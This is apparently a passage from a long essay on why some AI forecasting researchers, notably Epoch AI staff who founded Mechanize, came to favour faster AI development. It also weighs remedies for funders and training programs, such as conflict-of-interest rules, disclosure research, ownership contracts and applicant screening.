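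About 30 LessWrong users voted in a smaller poll, *Poll on De/Accelerating AI*. They tended to favor a global pause, now or soon, but almost none wanted one country or company to pause alone. They also strongly opposed never building AGI.

The field's leaders are worried, but they disagree about how much. Before a meeting on existential risk in February 2026, *Survey of AI safety leaders* asked attendees for the chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power by 2100. The 59 people who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25 percent, with a range of 5 to 95 percent. Jan Kulveit objected that the organizers had invited people partly for agreeing with one cluster of ideas, which he thought covered perhaps 30 percent of thinking about AI safety. Another reader pointed out that people who expect AGI to take a very long time have less reason to become safety leaders.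 *Big Picture AI Safety*, based on long interviews with experts in 2024, found more dissent from the standard views than the interviewers had expected.

The AE Studio result leaves about 40 researchers who didn't say they supported slowing down. Some were presumably neutral or unsure. If only one in ten of the 40 actively wanted AI sooner, about 3 percent of the field would be potential acceleration advocates. In a field of 1,000 people, that would be about 30 without anyone having changed their mind, which is more than enough to account for the few who have started companies.

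### Who was already inclined, and who moved

Selection explains Besiroglu and Erdil fairly well, but the evidence comes largely from Besiroglu himself and from Lin, who knew them only after they had begun working on AI. Neither Besiroglu nor Erdil left much public record of his views on the speed of AI development before he took up forecasting, so an early change of mind could have gone unnoticed.

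Barnett's longer record shows why joining effective altruism and joining Mechanize should be considered separately. If he had been an effective altruist for a decade by 2025, he wrote his skeptical posts of 2023 roughly eight years after joining. The posts are good evidence that he was a skeptic well before Mechanize, but they can't show that he was one when he first encountered the arguments. He has acknowledged that his views changed somewhat, so he may have become more optimistic inside the movement and then found an employer where his optimism was no obstacle.

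Epoch's hiring probably also helped the company's three founders find each other. Epoch employed people with different opinions of the danger from AI, and they worked on the same forecasts. A person who doubted the usual case for AI risk might have had trouble finding two like-minded co-founders at an organization whose staff all shared its donors' fears. Selection can therefore help explain why the company was founded, as well as why its founders held their views.

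A selection effect might explain why Sevilla was willing to question the usual arguments, since he chose to start an institute that would test them. But if he remembers correctly, he grew more skeptical of the risks while running Epoch, and a selection effect can't explain that change.

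## What could funders and training programs do differently?

Some of these explanations suggest conflicting remedies. A funder who thinks the evidence led forecasters to favor faster AI should protect their freedom to change their minds, but one who thinks the field admitted the wrong people will want to screen applicants' opinions, which makes that freedom harder to protect. Most rules that organizations had adopted by late 2026 deal with money, probably because it is the easiest cause to write rules about.

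### If the evidence changed their minds

Funders could check whether the people who changed their minds are right. They could pay skeptics and worried researchers to work through a disagreement together, publish both sides and name the findings that would persuade either side. This would be inexpensive, but it may not achieve much, since months of argument in the Forecasting Research Institute's projects changed few minds.

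Getting rid of the skeptics would be worse. If a forecasting group dismisses staff who conclude that AI is fairly safe, almost all the forecasts in its later reports will be alarming, and outsiders will be unable to tell whether this is due to the evidence or the staffing policy. Governments would then have a good reason to ignore the forecasts, including the correct ones.

Epoch AI tries to stay neutral on whether AI should advance faster. In *What is Epoch?* (2025), Jaime Sevilla wrote that its staff disagree about whether advancing AI will benefit society. Epoch will do work that speeds AI up or slows it down, as long as the main purpose is to inform the public. A donor who wants to reduce risk therefore can't assume that a grant to Epoch will do so, and has to judge whether better public information helps cautious people more than it helps people who want faster AI.

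### If they had different values

A funder can't tell from a proposal to study chip production whether the applicants want AI sooner. One EA Forum reader concluded from the Mechanize affair that funders should look at an organization's work as a whole, as well as the project they are asked to fund.

Funders and training programs could also ask people whether they would want AI development to continue if every developer agreed to stop, or whether they would accept a ten-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Barnett has publicly rejected a delay like that. Asking whether someone cares about AI safety would be less useful, because Sevilla could have sincerely answered yes while supporting faster AI.

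Applicants will give the expected answers if they think their place depends on them. To avoid this, a program could ask for their views on the speed of AI after it has made its offers, and promise that nobody will lose a place over their answers. Asking the same people again two years later would provide the before-and-after comparison that the field still lacks, though it wouldn't screen anyone out. MATS already surveys its alumni about jobs, publications and funding, so it could add a question about the speed of AI with almost no extra work.

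### Does an organization owe donors a refund?

During the argument over Mechanize, a commenter on the EA Forum asked whether Epoch should return its unspent donations or pass them on to another charity. The commenter said a progressive campaign group that turns moderate generally shouldn't spend progressives' donations on its new positions, but thought any change at Epoch was smaller than that and that the donors had arguably received the research they paid for. Epoch had been raising money in February 2023 to last until September 2025, so it could have described itself accurately then and still been spending the money after its leaders' views had changed.

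Another reader asked where the duty would end, giving the example of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, which has shifted its focus toward AI although some of its past donors may have cared more about its other work. A third reader thought the funders shared the responsibility, because Barnett had been open about his opinions and a funder who worried about them could have asked questions or demanded assurances before paying.

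Epoch would owe a refund if it had promised to pursue a particular aim and then dropped it, but no such promise is public. The timing of the donations is also uncertain, because Good Ventures dates its $4.1 million grant to February 2025, while Epoch lists the same amount under April 2024. Epoch also lists $8.5 million from Coefficient Giving in April 2025, the month of the launch.

Under a general duty to refund grants, an institute director who had to return $4 million on becoming less worried about AI would have a strong reason to stay worried or keep quiet. Shorter grants would leave less money unspent after a change of mind, but they would give funders more power over grantees and make it harder to offer secure jobs.

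A milder rule would require a grantee to report any major change in its aims, and the funder and grantee could then decide what to do with the remaining money. Coefficient Giving already checks grants against its research transparency guidelines and any legal restrictions before formally approving them, so it could add this requirement then.

### Rules about money

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires staff who investigate grants to list investments and relationships that could affect their judgment, including those with relatives, close friends, past employers and mentors, and to update the list at least once a year. Coefficient's lawyers may then recommend telling the other people who approve the grant, bringing in an independent reviewer or removing the staff member from the investigation. Staff may not trade shares in companies on a restricted list, and Coefficient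 discourages them from sitting on grantees' boards.

*COI policies for grantmakers* (2023) explains why a funder needs more than ordinary workplace rules. Those rules cover someone who gives a contract to a brother's company, but not a grantmaker whose entire social circle sees them as a source of money.

Coefficient's policy covers its own team, so it didn't apply to Besiroglu and Erdil, who were still working at Epoch when they announced Mechanize. Organizations that study AI need their own rules, and they have chosen very different ones:

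- METR takes no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones. It used to be less strict. Barnes, in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, wrote that METR was open to donations from such employees if they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half its funding. METR still makes heavy use of free access to the companies' models.
- Apollo Research charges the companies whose models it tests. According to Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally asks for the market price, refuses any payment that depends on the result, and turns down other grants or investments from those companies. Employees with a financial interest in a company take no part in evaluating it.
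- Epoch AI has worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and promises to disclose sponsorship and any access to its data. It also invests part of its funds in AI and chip stocks, so that it will have more money in the situations where its work matters most.

After the dispute over OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, Epoch promised to keep ownership of future benchmarks, give AI companies equal access to them and tell every contributor where the funding comes from.

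METR's rule is the cleanest, but it leaves METR dependent on donors and on companies that can withdraw access to their models. Apollo's customers know what they are buying, but a company that dislikes Apollo's findings could hire another tester next time. All three approaches do more to protect the research than to restrict researchers, who can still leave to start a company.

### Does disclosure work?

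Loewenstein, Cain and Sah pointed out in *The Limits of Transparency* that nearly every policy on conflicts of interest relies on disclosure. If readers know about a forecaster's investments, they can presumably allow for them.

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested this with jars of coins. One person, the estimator, saw each jar briefly from a distance and earned more for guessing its value accurately. An adviser examined the jar closely and sent the estimator a suggested value. Some advisers earned more when the estimator guessed accurately, and others when the estimator guessed high. The researchers revealed the second group's incentive to some estimators and hid it from others.

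Advisers whose pay depended on accuracy suggested about $16.50 on average. Those with a hidden incentive to aim high suggested about $20, and those with a disclosed incentive suggested about $24. Estimators who knew about the incentive trusted the advice less, but not by enough to cancel the extra exaggeration, so their guesses were slightly higher than those of estimators who didn't know.

*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined two reasons why advisers might exaggerate after a disclosure. They may expect people to discount what they say, or they may feel free to exaggerate once they have given fair warning. Sunita Sah replicated the work in 2019 and, like Cain and colleagues, found little or no sign that disclosure changed the guesses of people receiving advice or made those guesses less accurate. The effect on advisers is therefore better established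 than any harm to the people they advise.

Other experiments have found that disclosure helps, but Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that many of these make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. A sincerely biased adviser is harder to spot. Reputation can also restrain advisers. Deck and Tracy ran another coin-jar experiment and concluded in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

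A forecast about 2045 won't be tested for many years, so the fear of being caught exaggerating should restrain an AI forecaster less than someone estimating the number of coins in a jar, which anyone can count. Disclosing a stake in the answer still helps readers who can check the reasoning themselves, as they can with the Mechanize founders' estimate of task prices. When readers can't, a funder should prefer Apollo's approach and give the work to somebody with no stake.

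### Better pay and limits on selling funded work

Barnes wrote that hiring was the main limit on METR's research, and that rising pay at AI companies made it harder to raise enough money to hire. METR now promises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs" on its jobs page, *Careers*. But much of the gap in pay comes from stock. To match the $1.5 million in stock that OpenAI employees received on average in 2025, a nonprofit with 30 employees would have to spend $45 million a year, about twice Epoch's largest grant.

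Higher salaries might keep people who would rather do independent research but need to support a family. They probably wouldn't have kept Mechanize's founders, who wanted to build something. Higher pay could also attract people who care mainly about money, though such people can already earn more at AI companies.

A funder could instead limit what employees may sell. Epoch currently says that it isn't a company incubator, but that it is natural for staff to leave and start organizations. If they want to make money from work they did at Epoch, it "might negotiate deals with them at a fair price." A stricter contract could give the nonprofit ownership of all benchmarks, code and data, and require employees to tell its board once they begin planning a company. Critics of Mechanize's founders would then have known whether any of the company's products began at Epoch.

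Such a contract can protect a dataset but not what someone has learned about how models fail. A waiting period before joining or founding an AI company would go further, but California, where Mechanize is based, doesn't enforce most such agreements. A waiting period would also have made it harder for Marius Hobbhahn, another Epoch co-founder, to leave and start Apollo. Hobbhahn used what he had learned at Epoch to test AI for dangerous behavior, while Besiroglu used it to automate work.

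### If closeness to fast progress changed them

People who depend on an AI laboratory for their pay and friendships need a realistic way to leave. Funders can offer grants to people who leave, and training programs can find them mentors and jobs elsewhere. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* offered each fellow housing, meals, travel, $5,000 a month, and another $8,000 a month for computing. A few months of such support gives someone time to try independent research before accepting a job. But MATS also introduces fellows to mentors at AI companies, which can bring them closer to the laboratories. Researchers who stay away from the laboratories may lose access to the newest models, and some safety work is much harder without it.

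Some people have proposed that safety staff inside AI companies shouldn't own their employer's stock. Someone who decides whether a model is safe to release could lose a great deal of money by deciding that it isn't. Critics reply that losing the stock would be a large pay cut and would push strong researchers toward capabilities work. A company with enough cash could avoid this by paying safety staff the same amount in cash. Even then, safety staff would still have bosses and friends who wanted the model released.

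Research groups can also limit who learns the most useful findings. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sorts information into six levels. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved may know about a company's unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. METR shares its own methods more widely among its staff and eventually publishes much of that work. Apollo Research starts every new project at its highest level of secrecy and requires a reason to lower it.

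These rules reduce the number of people who could take a sensitive finding to a competitor, but also the number of colleagues who can spot a mistake. They do nothing about the people who made the discovery, who know the most about how to use it.

### If they thought AI would come anyway

In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo mainly recommends habits of reasoning. He compares someone who speeds AI up now in order to make it safer later to an investor who thinks the market is a bubble but plans to sell just before it bursts. The plan could work, but everyone else is making similar plans, and each person who buys makes the bubble bigger.

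He therefore recommends choosing as if you were deciding for many people, because others may copy you and people who reason like you will probably reach the same decision. Suppose that 100 researchers can each take a job that would bring AGI forward by one day, and each thinks somebody else will take the job if they refuse. If all 100 refuse, there may be nobody left to do the work, in which case AGI arrives 100 days later. A researcher who chooses for all 100 can't justify taking the job by saying that someone else would take it anyway.

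This habit should help reluctant racers most. It wouldn't stop Barnett, who thinks faster AI is good and would presumably be glad if all 100 took the jobs. It could also mislead someone whose situation really is unusual, such as the only safety researcher who could prevent a bad decision at a laboratory.

Ngo also wants people to state in advance the beliefs behind a decision, admit when events prove one of them wrong, and announce when they come to rely on different ones. He prefers statements from individuals, because no particular person has to answer for a group's statement. He argues that if Dario Amodei had publicly said he didn't intend Anthropic to advance AI's capabilities, its employees and the wider field could have responded more effectively when the company began to do so.

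A training program could ask each fellow to spend an hour writing down what would make them leave a safety job, join an AI company or support a pause, then send them the page two years later. Besiroglu did something similar when he told Patel what would change his mind about timing. But people can choose conditions that are unlikely to be met, or decide afterward that what happened didn't count.

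Ngo's last standard is a willingness to give up money, prestige or power. He cites the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which kept its research private by default in case it sped up AI. But Kulveit's group found that people seldom get credit for what they don't do. Daniel Kokotajlo became known for his integrity after he joined OpenAI and then left. If he had refused to join, he might have shown even more foresight, but hardly anyone would have noticed. Kulveit would rather change the incentives than ask people to keep making sacrifices.

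Funders could try to reward restraint, but they would have trouble distinguishing a researcher who withheld a good idea from one who never had any. Researchers could deposit a sealed, dated description of an idea, which a funder could open after someone else published it. Ngo believes that an independent researcher known as Janus understood the value of having models reason in steps more than a year before the technique became common, and kept fairly quiet about it. A sealed description could have earned Janus a grant later, but it would also have been a target for theft.

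### If the field recruited the wrong people

After the Mechanize launch, Chris Leong argued on LessWrong that forecasting and testing groups should be more careful about whom they hire. He accepted that these groups benefit from a mix of views, which counters bias, and from outsiders being able to talk to them freely. But he thought both benefits depend on people who are less worried about AI not using what they learn to profit from the AI boom. In his view, three people from one organization had now done so, which damaged trust and weakened the case for funding it.

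An Epoch employee replied that this would create "an intellectual bubble." The employee wrote that people will naturally use what they learn for purposes they think are good, and that the safety community would be worse off if it relied only on forecasts from committed safety advocates. Leong answered that people should listen to the best forecasters, whatever their opinions, but that a funder needn't pay for work it expects to do harm overall.

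Someone else pointed out that professions commonly restrict how their members use information, whatever those members think is best. Doctors, lawyers and people with inside knowledge of a company all accept such limits. Another person replied that in those cases everyone knows the rule beforehand, and that nobody had shown which information the founders had used, or how. A rule that protects specific secrets is workable, but a rule against ever using what you learned from someone in ways they would dislike is much broader and would also bind former OpenAI employees who warn the public about OpenAI.

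When this critic asked what the founders had misused, Leong answered that they were recklessly accelerating AI, but the two sides already disagreed about whether faster AI is bad. Leong's argument about hiring was stronger, because an employer may turn down a candidate who plans to use the job to prepare an AI startup, even if the plan breaks no rule. But if safety funders pay only people who share their fears, skeptical forecasters will have to work for investors and AI companies, which may keep the results private.

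A third group blamed Epoch's management more than its hiring. They thought Epoch should have avoided projects such as testing how well AI can operate a computer, and should have given Besiroglu less authority. However, he had been associate director from the beginning, so his authority didn't come from a mistaken promotion. Leong doubted that an organization could permanently bar a competent person from leadership without damaging relations among its staff.

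Leong also predicted that Epoch would find it harder to raise money, but that didn't happen with its main funder, Coefficient Giving. Epoch lists about $26 million in grants from Coefficient in 2026, roughly twice what Coefficient had given it in total up to March 2025.

Training programs already screen for motivation. *Applying to MATS* lists strong motivation for a career in AI safety research as a criterion, though it encourages people to apply even if they don't meet every criterion. Before its summer 2023 program, MATS explained that an applicant with other motives might learn to advance AI faster and might take the place of someone who wanted to reduce the risk. It also estimated that one additional typical MATS fellow working on safety was worth 5 to 10 additional typical capabilities researchers. By that estimate, the program does more good than harm even if some fellows join AI companies,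 but the same reasoning doesn't extend to fellows who start them.

More recently, an internal memo urged MATS to filter more aggressively for commitment to safety. An unsigned analysis of MATS's summer 2026 admissions shows that this would be hard. Agreement with MATS's ranking of AI risks predicted mentors' choices only modestly, and the number of kinds of safety activity an applicant had taken part in predicted them barely better than chance. Because the analysis measured only mentors' choices, it can't show what anyone will do five years later.

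Even predicting how fellows will perform in the program is difficult. In MATS (2026), a companion analysis, information from applications explained 8 to 34 percent of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the group. Coding test scores predicted who got in, but not how mentors rated them.

Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 applicants to a program would one day work openly to speed AI up, and that the program has a test that identifies 8 of them and wrongly flags only 10 percent of everyone else. That would be far better than any known test, but the program would still turn away 107 people, 99 of them by mistake. Some of the 99 would be the independent thinkers a forecasting group most needs, and the applicants best at hiding their views would still get in.

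MATS added a track for founders in autumn 2026. Screening a few dozen would-be founders closely is more practical than screening thousands of applicants, and the founders are the people who could do the most good or harm. A program could ask each of them what they would build, who would buy it and what they would do if their safety product sold mainly because it made models more capable.

### Which measures help under which explanations

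An asterisk marks a measure that would help under at least three of the six explanations.

| Measure | Explanations under which it would help | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about views after admission and again two years later* | Changed beliefs, values, closeness, recruitment | It finds the cause but prevents nothing by itself |
| State in advance what a decision rests on* | Changed beliefs, money, closeness, inevitability | People can choose conditions that are never met |
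| Agree in writing who owns and may sell funded work* | All six, because it applies whatever the motive | It can't cover skills and general knowledge |
| Restrict who sees sensitive findings* | All six, for the same reason | Fewer colleagues can catch mistakes |
| Pay for serious debate between skeptics and worried researchers | Changed beliefs | Few people change their minds |
| Require grantees to report a major change of aims | Changed beliefs, values | Leaders may hide a change to protect their funding |
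| Disclose financial interests | Money | Advisers may exaggerate more |
| Keep people with a stake out of the work | Money | Small groups may lack anyone else with the expertise |
| Raise pay and fund work outside AI companies | Money, closeness | Matching stock awards is very expensive |
| Choose as if for many people | Inevitability | It doesn't restrain people who think faster AI is good |
| Screen applicants' opinions | Values, recruitment | It rejects many good people and rewards those who hide their views |
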